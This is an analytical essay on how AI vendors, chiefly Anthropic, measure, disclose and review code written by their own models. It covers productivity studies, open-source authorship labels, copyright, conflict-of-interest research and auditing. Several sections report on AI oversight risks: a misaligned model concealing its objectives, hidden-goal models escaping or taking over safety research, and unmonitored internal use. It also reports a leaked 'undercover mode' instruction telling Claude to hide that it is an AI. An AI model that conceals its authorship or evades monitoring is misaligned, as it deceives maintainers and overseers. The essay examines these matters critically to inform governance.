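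Even so, Redwood Research concluded that the claim was probably false. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across Anthropic and about 90% on a minority of teams. Counting all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once, would bring the company-wide share closer to 90%. Amodei could have meant this broader count, but most listeners would not have understood him that way. A month earlier he had said "70, 80, 90%", a range wide enough to suggest that he had no precise measurement in mind.

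Redwood's 50% estimate is an informed impression rather than a count, and it rests partly on conversations that readers can't check. Anthropic's June article gives the share for May 2026 and for the period before February 2025, but not for October 2025, so it neither confirms nor refutes the estimate.

Later figures make Amodei's prediction look better, but they do not make it true that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code in October 2025. Redwood expected a reasonable version of the prediction to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. Fourteen months after the prediction, Anthropic measured the share of its code written by AI at over 80%, and a slightly different definition could put it above 90%. Amodei was therefore right about the direction but perhaps half a year or more too early.

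Redwood Research was more troubled that Amodei had not clearly corrected himself. He had an incentive to make his prediction look right and AI progress look fast, and Anthropic also asks the public to trust its warnings about AI risks. Redwood suggested that the company publish the share of its code written by its models in an official document, with an exact definition. The June article mostly did this, and its footnote is more useful than any of the earlier interviews.

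### From share to productivity and quality

AI can write a large share of the code while raising productivity only a little. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI takes over 90% of the writing and directing it takes no time, the same work takes 73% as long, a speedup of about 1.4 times. The engineer can gain much more only if AI also helps with the other 70%.

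Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A reader objected that the gain could be that small for merged code only if Anthropic had let its standards fall far, and said they would have been surprised by a gain below fourfold. But merged code can be well written and still have little value. If Claude builds a good dashboard that nobody would have bothered to build by hand, it adds thousands of lines to the total written by AI but little value to the company.

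Anthropic's own figures show that code output can grow faster than productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, a figure Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

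In July, METR (2026) tried to estimate the productivity of Anthropic's researchers from the company's volume of code. One version of the calculation, which assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, gave a gain of 2.33 to 2.66 times. METR then listed reasons why this might still be too high. AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. It might write some code more than 20 times faster, but that code might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal. Researchers might also write code with AI because they enjoy it, whether or not it helps their research. Anthropic could settle some of these questions with internal data.

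Anthropic also has an incentive to report large productivity gains for individual engineers, which help sell Claude Code, but a small effect on overall AI progress, because a large acceleration would raise concerns under its own safety policy. In 2026 it reported that the median staff estimate of the productivity gain was fourfold, and that the overall effect on progress was "well short of" double. Both can be true, since faster engineers still have to wait for computing power and for experiments to finish. But Anthropic also estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up people's work about fivefold would be enough. If that is right, either the staff estimate is too high or Anthropic was closer to doubling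 its progress than it said.

AI tends to show a smaller effect on the software released than on the amount of code written. The blog post *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites work by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases. For 7,524 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, Epoch AI instead asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to estimate how long each change would take a person, and used the median. This method gives less credit for length alone, and no one company's model decides the result, but the same padded code could inflate all three estimates.

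A count of AI-written code also doesn't measure its quality. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by the middle of 2026. Yet a spokesperson had already put Claude's share of the code at 70% to 90% in January 2026. Anthropic's example from April 2026 is a better advertisement because it describes a drop in errors, which customers would notice. Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand.

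### Vendor-run and independent studies

GitHub ran the best-known early experiment on productivity with researchers from Microsoft and MIT. In 2022 they recruited 95 professional programmers and asked them to write a small web server in JavaScript. A randomly chosen group could use Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next few lines. That group finished 55.8% faster, averaging about 71 minutes compared with 161 for the others. The random assignment was sound, but the estimate was imprecise. The task was also short and self-contained, and similar tasks would have appeared many times in Copilot's training data.

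METR's trial in early 2025 used much harder conditions. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Their misjudgment is a good reason to be wary of staff surveys like Anthropic's. METR's Joel Becker discusses why skilled professionals find it hard to judge their own speed in Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*.

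Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and in February 2026 it reported that it no longer trusted the design. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. Many developers refused to take part or held back certain tasks because they did not want to work without AI. The experiment therefore likely missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and the true gain was probably larger.

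A study published in Science in January 2026 covered far more people but had no random assignment. Researchers trained a program to recognize AI-written functions in over 30 million Python commits by about 160,000 developers on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States and that output rose by 3.6%, with only experienced developers benefiting. In *100% AI-Generated Code*, Ashley (2026) contrasts these results with Cherny's 100% as evidence of a gap between vendors' claims and reality. However, the study's data ended in 2024, before Claude Code existed, so much of the gap could reflect a year of progress. Ashley is right that Cherny's experience is a poor guide to what an ordinary company can expect, because he runs the team that builds the tool.

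| Study | Run by | Design | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Copilot experiment, 2022 | Vendor | Randomized; 95 programmers, one small task | 55.8% less time |
| METR's first trial, 2025 | Independent | Randomized; 16 developers, 246 tasks in familiar projects | 19% more time |
| METR's follow-up, 2025–26 | Independent | Randomized; 57 developers, more than 800 tasks | 4% to 18% less time, uncertain |
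| Science study, 2026 | Independent | Observational; about 160,000 developers | 3.6% more output |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026 | Vendor | Comparison with colleagues who did not adopt the tools | About 24% more merged pull requests |

In this small group, the vendors' studies found larger gains. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the reported gain in software development at 26%, close to the Microsoft result. But the studies differ in many ways besides sponsorship. GitHub's study used a new program that anyone could write from scratch, while METR's used old projects whose developers already knew the code well and had less to gain from help. The tools improved rapidly over the four years the studies span. Some studies measured how long the work took, and others measured how much was completed.

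Sponsors can also affect results without distorting any single study. A vendor decides which question to ask and can leave a disappointing experiment unpublished without anyone outside the company knowing. In a fairer test of whether sponsorship matters, a vendor and an outside group would both publish their plans, then give the same tool and tasks to similar developers.

Independent studies do not always produce low numbers. According to The Rundown AI, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to vaguer research problems.

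### Unflattering results from OpenAI

OpenAI has published useful evidence against taking measures of AI output at face value. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. That figure measures how long the agents ran, so an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full day. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code its researchers produce is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how it relates to research progress. It also found that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

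OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). By October, its agents were completing an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. More than half of the tasks in each group still failed or needed a person. The Rundown AI notes that researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable work. Researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop".

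Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model for its users. Even with this failure rate on complex tasks, a company could have AI write nearly all of its code if engineers made the agents retry until the code worked.

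OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these numbers, which a customer could reasonably hold against Codex. But publishing them also partly serves OpenAI's interests. The company has said it does not yet know how to fully automate AI research safely, so evidence that people still do much of the work is reassuring.

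## What users, investors and other projects are told

OpenAI's figures serve its own interests, but they also help customers decide which tasks to give an agent. People who rely on AI-written code make quite different decisions, so a disclosure that is useful to some may be less useful to others.

| Audience | Decision | What they most need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the software | Whether to install an update | Who checked it, what still fails, how to go back |
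| Buyers of a coding agent | Whether to pay for it | What the advertised result cost and which work failed |
| Maintainers of other projects | Whether to review and accept a change | Whether AI wrote it, which model, whether a person has read it, who can license it |
| Investors | What the company is worth | How far it depends on its own model, who owns the code, who pays for defects |

A user learns little from being told that AI wrote an update, because that is true of both careful and careless code translations. The model's name matters more to a maintainer, who may have seen that model make the same mistake before. Users, maintainers, investors and other projects all need to know what the speaker gains, so they know which claims to check first.

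The timing of disclosure also matters. Sumner's account of the Bun rewrite covered most of what a user would want to know, but it appeared three weeks after Claude Code's users had started running the code. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it disclosed that the model had debugged the software used to test it, so customers could take that into account before adopting the model.

### Authorship labels in open-source projects

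Each commit, or saved change, carries a short message describing it. By convention, the message can end with a line such as `Co-authored-by: Name <email>`, and GitHub displays that name beside the commit author's. People invented the line for pairs of programmers, and coding agents now use it as an authorship label. Claude Code adds a line naming Claude by default, though users can turn it off in the settings.

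The co-author label is ordinary text, so anyone can delete it or add a false one. It doesn't show how much of the code the model wrote or whether anyone read the result. It also suggests that the model shares responsibility for the code, which a model can't do.

The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, handles this better. Its developers already end each contribution with a `Signed-off-by` line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's license. The kernel's documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only a person can make the legal certification. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. A separate line, `Assisted-by`, names the agent and the version of the model.

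Recording the model's version helps maintainers find code that may have the same flaw. If someone discovers that one version habitually mishandles a certain kind of lock, maintainers can search for every labeled change that version helped write. They would have to search far more code if the labels only mentioned AI.

LLVM, a set of compiler tools that many programming languages rely on, also allows contributions made with AI. Its policy requires contributors to read and review everything the model produced before asking anyone else to, and to be able to answer questions about it. They must label contributions that contain substantial AI-generated material. The policy bars agents that act in the project's spaces without a person's approval.

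Zig's code of conduct forbids using language models for pull requests, bug reports and comments, including to translate comments. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation defends the ban by arguing that maintainers review a newcomer's first change mainly as an investment in the newcomer, who may become a trusted contributor. On this view, reviewing an agent's change wastes the maintainer's time even if the change is flawless.

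| Project | AI-written contributions | Label | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed | Agent and model version | The person who signs off |
| LLVM | Allowed if a person has reviewed them | Needed for substantial AI content | The contributor |
| Zig | Banned | None | – |

The ban affected Bun before the rewrite. Bun's team kept its own modified copy of the Zig compiler. Willison reported in April 2026 that the team had made this copy compile Bun about four times faster but did not plan to offer the changes to Zig, citing the ban. The team followed the rule openly, but Zig may have lost a useful improvement. Its developers might have rejected the design anyway.

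All three policies depend on contributors' honesty. Maintainers can't reliably recognize AI-written code by reading it, so a contributor who removes the label usually won't be caught.

### The Claude Code leak and the undercover setting

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code by including a source map in a public release. A source map is a debugging file that connects a finished program to the code behind it. NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering* (2026) reports that the leak contained 512,000 lines and that a similar one had occurred in early 2025.

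Readers soon found a setting called undercover mode. VentureBeat quoted its instructions, which told Claude that it was working undercover in a public repository and that its messages must contain no internal Anthropic information. The instructions also said, "Do not blow your cover." Forbidden material included the code names of unreleased models, internal project names, Slack channels, the phrase "Claude Code", any mention that the writer was an AI, and `Co-authored-by` lines.

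The setting applied to Anthropic's employees, not to customers. According to Alex Kim, a developer who published an analysis of the code, it turned on automatically unless Claude Code recognized the repository as internal. Employees could force it on but not off. This was to guard against leaks of model code names, according to a comment in the code.

That is a reasonable aim, and it explains most of the list, but not the ban on mentioning AI. A line reading "written with AI assistance" would reveal no code name, and Anthropic's customers were by default adding a line that named Claude. An employee who used the setting to contribute to Zig would have broken Zig's rule, and Zig's maintainers would have had no way to know. In a project that requires labels, the employee would have had to add one by hand.

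However, the code shows only what Claude Code would do in such a repository, not that any employee sent unlabeled AI code to a project that prohibited it. Nobody seems to have published a list of such changes. Anthropic could settle the matter by identifying its employees' contributions to outside projects and labeling them retroactively.

Anthropic's public statement described the leak as a packaging problem caused by human error and said that it exposed no customer data. The statement did not address undercover mode. Cherny explained that the release process had several manual steps and that the team had missed one. NineTwoThree quotes his proposed remedy as "more automation & claude checking the results". Automating a step that people forget is sensible, but a vendor has reason to favor blaming human error and prescribing more use of its own product, whether or not that is right.

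The leak also gave users information that Anthropic's advertising had not. According to one comment, 1,279 sessions had each failed at least 50 times in a row while trying to shorten a long conversation, wasting about 250,000 requests a day. NineTwoThree says the fix took three lines and criticizes Anthropic for shipping the program with the problem documented but unsolved. The same article emphasizes a 3,167-line function, but the recorded failures are more serious, since the function would be hard for people to maintain but may have worked well. Users whose sessions kept failing would have gained more from a public list of known problems than from hearing that Claude Code wrote all of its own code.

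### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to be more careful in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 as it prepared to sell shares. Buyers were meant to rely on this document, and US law lets investors sue if such a filing contains material false statements or omits facts needed to make its statements accurate. A conference talk also carries some legal risk, but less. According to the cover page, the commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, so the filing is still the company's own account.

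Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 filing that its Claude models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, including safety research (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company warns that a misaligned model working inside it could damage this research, leave security holes in its software or affect how it trains later models. Anthropic also warns that it could lose visibility into its own operations, and that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned as they get better at concealing their objectives.

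This describes the arrangement much more frankly than most of Anthropic's advertising does. Cherny had said in June that Claude's reviewing agents catch "pretty much every bug", while Anthropic warned investors that relying on Claude could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. Both statements can be true, because a process that catches nearly every bug can still miss a disastrous one. But Claude Code customers would benefit from the warning as much as investors would.

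The passage attributes the danger to misaligned behavior, but an aligned model can also introduce a vulnerability through a mistake about how a library works, and this is probably the more common cause at present. To estimate the cost of defects, an investor would need to know how often Claude's code fails, how quickly the company finds out and whether customers can claim compensation. Nolan reports a warning that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, but ordinary failures also affect a software company's costs.

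"A large and growing share" is also vaguer than the measured figure of over 80% that Anthropic published in June. Ducellier (2026) reported on the filing under the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude"). "Claude's code" could mean the model, the coding tool or everything the company builds, and the share would be different for each. Investors would be better off with the June definition and an up-to-date number.

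Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. If he is right, investors have bought shares in a company that thinks it needs to rely more on Claude's work, even though it warns them that this reliance could make its problems harder to see. He also thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

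*Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes a statement that courts have not authoritatively settled how copyright law and open-source licenses apply to training AI models. This is a warning that Anthropic might have to pay for the material Claude learned from. Investors also face the copyright risk that Anthropic might be unable to stop other people from copying what Claude writes.

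### Who owns code that an AI wrote

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Anyone may write a program that sorts photographs by date, but may not copy another programmer's code to do it. A person using a coding agent might supply only the idea and leave all of the expression to the model.

US copyright law requires a human author. The Free Software Foundation Europe's guide *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) traces this position to a 1965 statement by the US Copyright Office. The office asked whether a person had created the work with a computer's help, or whether a machine had "conceived and executed" the elements that make it a work of authorship. The office reaffirmed this approach for modern AI in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*.

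The report concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. Rewriting a prompt many times doesn't change this, because the model still determines how the result is expressed. But a person can own some parts of a work made with AI. If an engineer writes a function and has Claude tidy it, the engineer's expression may survive in the result. An engineer can also own creative changes to Claude's code, or a creative selection and arrangement of pieces that Claude wrote. The protection covers only the human contribution.

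The best-known court case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, began when computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that the author must be human. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision on March 2, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*), which does not mean it endorsed the ruling. Because Thaler's application named no human author, the courts did not have to decide how much a person must contribute, which is the question that matters for most software.

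Guadamuz (2026), a legal academic, doubts in *AI has no copyright?* that the popular rule "AI works have no copyright" is as settled as people think. He points out that the usual examples all come from the United States, and that if the rule were true and even a quarter of new code came from AI, much of one of the world's most profitable industries would be in the public domain. The law might have to change to avoid this, or existing doctrines might already be flexible enough.

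Large consequences don't make the rule wrong, and the industry could probably manage with weaker copyright. Much of Claude Code's value comes from a model that runs on Anthropic's computers, and someone with a copy of the program would still have to pay to use that model. Guadamuz is right that copyright protection varies by country. British law has protected computer-generated works without a human author since 1988 and treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. FSFE reports that most EU governments that answered a 2024 questionnaire thought existing law was adequate and accepted protection only where the human creative input was significant.

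Open-source projects have a particular reason to care, because a license works only if the copyright owner can forbid copying and then permit it on certain conditions. As FSFE explains, nobody can attach conditions to code in the public domain. This would matter little to a project that asks users only to keep a notice, but much more to one with a copyleft license, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. A company could take the unprotected parts, improve them and keep the improvements secret.

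Claude translated Bun's Rust code from an existing program written in Zig. Any creative choices that people made in the Zig version may still be protected by copyright where they survive in the Rust version. A program that Claude wrote from a one-paragraph request would have a weaker claim to protection. But Claude had been contributing to the Zig version for months, so identifying the human expression would require a careful search through the old commits. Accurate authorship labels would make that search much easier.

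### The takedown notices

After the leak, Anthropic asked GitHub to remove copies of Claude Code under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A company sending such a notice must state in good faith that the copying is unauthorized and declare under penalty of perjury that it is acting for the copyright owner. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. TechCrunch reported that some were legitimate copies of material Anthropic had itself made public, and that the company called the scale of the takedown an accident. Anthropic withdrew the notice for all but one repository and 96 copies of it.

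Anthropic was asserting copyright in a program that Cherny had described, less than a month earlier, as 100% written by Claude Code. He had also said that Claude wrote all of his code and that he didn't make even small edits by hand. The second claim is especially awkward for a company asserting copyright, because editing a model's output is one way a person can gain copyright in it.

The notices were probably still justified. In May 2025 Cherny estimated that Claude had written about 80% of Claude Code. People had written the rest, a substantial amount, and some of their work presumably survived. Engineers may also have structured the program creatively enough for copyright to cover the arrangement. Someone who republished the entire program would have copied those parts too. Anthropic would have a weaker claim against a rival who took a single file that Claude had written from a prompt.

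No court examined any of this, because GitHub can act on a notice without deciding who owns the code. Before suing, however, the owner of an American work generally has to apply for registration, and the Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial. The defendant could then cite the company's advertising against it. Cherny's remarks would not decide the case, since "written by Claude" may describe who typed the code and not who made the creative choices. But because of them, Anthropic would have to produce evidence of what its engineers had contributed.

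Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are documenting their engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in valuable projects and relying more on trade secrets. The first two practices could also improve review, because engineers have to make creative decisions before they can record them. Trade secrecy has the opposite effect, because it gives a company a reason to hide its code from outsiders who might find mistakes.

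A vendor now has a reason to emphasize the model's contribution when it sells a coding agent and the engineers' contribution when it defends its copyright. A reader who sees only one of these accounts of the code should ask how the company would describe it for the other purpose. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to keep one record of what the model and the engineers each contributed and use it for both purposes.

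### Whether disclosure improves decisions

Even accurate disclosure can have bad effects. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to guess the value of coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine the jars more closely and sent the guessers a suggested value.

The researchers paid some advisers when the guess was accurate and others when it was high. They told only some of the guessers about the payments for high guesses.

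| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | About $16 | About $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $4 more than those paid for accuracy, and those with a disclosed conflict added roughly another $4. Disclosure also made the guessers more skeptical, but they reduced the suggestions by only about $3 more, too little to offset the extra exaggeration.

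Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser who expects skepticism may exaggerate to counteract it, and an adviser who has given a warning may feel entitled to exaggerate. In a later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), they found similar effects when people estimated house prices. They also found evidence that people consider biased advice less unethical once the adviser has disclosed the conflict.

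A vendor could react the same way. A team that has labeled a release as AI-written might feel that users have accepted the risk and so spend less time testing it. Users who see the label would know to be more careful, but not how much more careful to be.

But the coin experiment lacked many of the restraints that vendors face. Its advisers were anonymous and had no professional duty to the guessers, who could not punish them. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when investors could penalize a biased adviser, even at a cost to themselves. Customers who can switch to another coding agent have a similar power. Sunita Sah (2019) found that disclosure could make advice less biased when the setting reminded advisers of a duty to put clients first. Engineers have such a duty under their code of ethics, but a sales team may give it little thought.

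Disclosing a conflict can also make people feel obliged to follow advice even though they trust it less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict sometimes complied more, because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. This is more of a concern for an engineer whose manager has recommended the company's own agent than for someone installing an update alone.

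Disclosure can change what advisers do before they give any advice. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it, so that they could report having none. A vendor cannot easily give up its interest in its own model, but it can choose who reviews the code. If every release had to state whether anyone outside the company had reviewed it, some vendors would pay for a review to avoid having to say no.

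Contributors who label their AI use honestly may also lose trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found across 13 experiments that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for their work. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use. Disclosure is therefore the better choice for contributors who expect to be caught, but the rest have a reason to stay silent. Voluntary labels will probably miss much of the code from contributors with the most to hide, which is why it matters that undercover mode removes such labels.

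These findings suggest that vendors should use disclosure to give people a record they can act on, rather than rely on it to make readers cautious. A label naming the model makes a failure easier to trace, which raises the vendor's expected loss from careless work even if no user reads the label. An outside tester can use a list of unreviewed changes to decide where to begin. General warnings are much less useful. Anthropic's filing devotes about 94 pages to risks, and Mowshowitz describes most of the text in such filings as repetitive boilerplate that no one will read.

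### A model disclosure for a release

A useful statement would be short, appear before people install the software, and make claims that someone could later prove wrong. The following example describes an imaginary database program, Lantern, whose maker, Northfield, also sells a coding model called Heron. All the numbers are invented.

> Northfield owns Lantern and sells Heron, the model that wrote most of this release. Northfield earns more if customers trust Heron's code, and it plans to use this release in its advertising. The engineers who approved the release own Northfield shares. Heron 2.1 wrote 82% of the lines merged since version 2.9, not counting tests and generated files. Every change is labelled with the model version and the employee responsible for it. For 130 of the 412 merged changes, including every change to passwords, payments and stored data, an employee who had not requested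 the change read all of the code. A separate session of Heron reviewed the other 282, and no second person read them. The release page lists both groups. An outside firm spent ten days examining how Lantern stores data. Northfield paid the firm but could not edit its report. Northfield has fixed six of the seven faults the firm found. The seventh can lose the last few seconds of data if the power fails during a backup. Nobody outside Northfield has examined the rest of the release. Three features that worked in version 2.9, described on the release page, do not work in this one. Users can return to version 2.9 without losing data, and Northfield will provide security fixes for it for another twelve months. Northfield claims copyright only in what its employees wrote, creatively edited or arranged, and the project's records identify those parts. A Northfield employee, not a model, will answer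 reports of lost data within one working day. If Heron's code caused the loss, Northfield will publish the cause and the names of the people and models that reviewed the change.

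## What governance research and law say

No major AI law in the United States or the European Union seems to require a statement like Northfield's, and researchers have written little about the conflict of interest that would make one useful.

### How closely researchers have addressed the conflict

Nobody seems to have published a governance paper mainly about a vendor that ships, reviews and advertises code written by its own model. Most of the relevant work is about auditing or internal deployment (a company's use of its own AI systems for its own work).

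A few papers touch on part of the problem. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, has a section on conflicts of interest, but only about who pays for studies of the tools. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) examines what happens when new models learn from code that older ones wrote. Review normally removes some of the bad code before it reaches the next model's training data. If the model reviews its own code, however, the reviewer has the same faults as the writer, and both the writing and the reviewing can get worse together. Bun's code is public, so a mistake that Claude made and approved there could end up in a later Claude's training data, even if nobody profited from approving the code.

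*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues more broadly that companies cannot credibly evaluate the AI systems they build, just as they cannot audit their own accounts. The paper is about how models handle sensitive topics, and it offers its own evaluation method as a remedy. The claim seems too strong for open-source software, which outsiders can test, but it applies better to judgments such as whether a release is ready.

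### Models that work on their own safeguards

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, comes closest to the subject in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. He observes that AI companies use powerful unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyze safety tests, and he concludes from public material that this work goes largely unmonitored. Keeping a prototype car on the manufacturer's grounds protects pedestrians, but Adler thinks an AI model is more like a germ in a laboratory because it might escape, perhaps through a weakness in the security code it helped write.

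Adler asks companies, at a minimum, to record all internal use of their most advanced models, search the records for signs of deception, and follow up on what they find. As models improve, he would add controls that can stop a dangerous action in progress. A commenter on his post warned that AI models sometimes remove essential features when tidying up code, so a security check could disappear without any deception. Adler's records would help engineers trace that too, if they searched for mistakes as well as deception.

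Adler advises outsiders to assume that a company can't see everything its models do internally unless it says otherwise. This is a sensible default, though a company's silence is weak evidence of what it does in private. Somebody also has to read the records, and when Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins, Claude did much of the reading. Better record-keeping may therefore only move the self-review to a later stage.

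Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025). They argue that the most advanced systems will first operate inside the companies that build them, because a company gains most by automating the work of its own scarce researchers. They worry most that a model with hidden goals would help build its successors, or even take over safety research, and gain resources without anyone noticing.

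They recommend testing models for such scheming before internal use, limiting who may use them, and preparing emergency plans with governments. They also propose an internal team and a separate board to oversee internal deployment, and a system card, a safety document that the company would share with selected staff and government agencies before employees start using a model. Sumner rewrote Bun with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so under this proposal a system card would have existed before he began.

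The proposed team and board could stop an engineer from rushing a release, but they would be part of the vendor and share its interest in a successful launch. Stix and colleagues also deliberately limit their report to loss of control and the concentration of power. It doesn't cover the more ordinary case in which a well-behaved model writes a bug and the company is too eager to ship the software.

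### Outside auditors and their independence

Research on auditing deals more directly with who checks a company's products. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes first-party audits, which a company conducts on its own products, from second-party audits by a customer and third-party audits by an outsider. It warns that a third-party audit can be little better than a first-party one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and decides what to do with the results. For example, HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit, controlled its scope and required readers to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

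The evidence comes from many industries. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the audited companies did. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested tend to prefer lenient stations. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were easier on businesses they had inspected before. The randomized trial is the most convincing because it changed how auditors were paid and measured the effect.

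Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, apply such lessons to the leading AI companies. They want outsiders with access to private information to verify the companies' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover the whole organization, including its internal use of AI, and the paper counts buggy code among the failures developers need to prevent. Of its four levels of assurance, the first matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

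Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, and auditing firms to avoid depending heavily on one client. Other fields commonly limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but they concede that this limit may be too strict for an industry with so few clients. They would separate auditing from consulting and require a waiting period when people move between auditors and AI companies. A recent employee could still help with a narrow technical question, but not lead the audit.

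Many people calling for audits have a stake in them. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and could gain work if audits became compulsory. They also include Adler, Stix and Stephen Casper, whose own writing on internal deployment supports similar conclusions. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected people would be, although their argument about payment rests on evidence from other industries.

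### Access, secrecy and payment

Critics can reasonably object that outside assessors lack the access and skill they need. Brundage and colleagues report that assessments often last days and rarely more than a few weeks, and they estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, presents the objection that Illinois has mandated an audit by a profession that does not exist. The shortage is less severe for ordinary software, because companies have long hired security firms to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. But even an excellent firm could read only a small part of the code Claude writes.

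Brundage and colleagues reply that product-testing laboratories multiplied once demand was high enough. But that took decades, and a rushed expansion could produce auditors who only fill in checklists. Government inspectors would not have to please a client, but agencies struggle to match private salaries and keep specialists.

Audits could also leak secrets. A common solution is to let a few auditors read sensitive material on the company's premises under a nondisclosure agreement. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an unfavorable conclusion. They also suggest using AI to summarize material that is too sensitive to share. This would be risky if the vendor's own model wrote the summary, since an auditor checking Claude's work might be relying on Claude to describe it.

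Payment is harder to fix, because even an auditor with a fixed fee may want repeat business. Raji and colleagues favor having a regulator or accrediting body choose the auditor, or paying the auditor from a central fund. Brundage and colleagues also mention insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, but the paper recommends no particular arrangement and calls for more research. A central fund seems the best starting point because it has experimental support, though the trial involved pollution, which is easier to measure than the quality of a safety argument.

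### The limits on auditors after Enron

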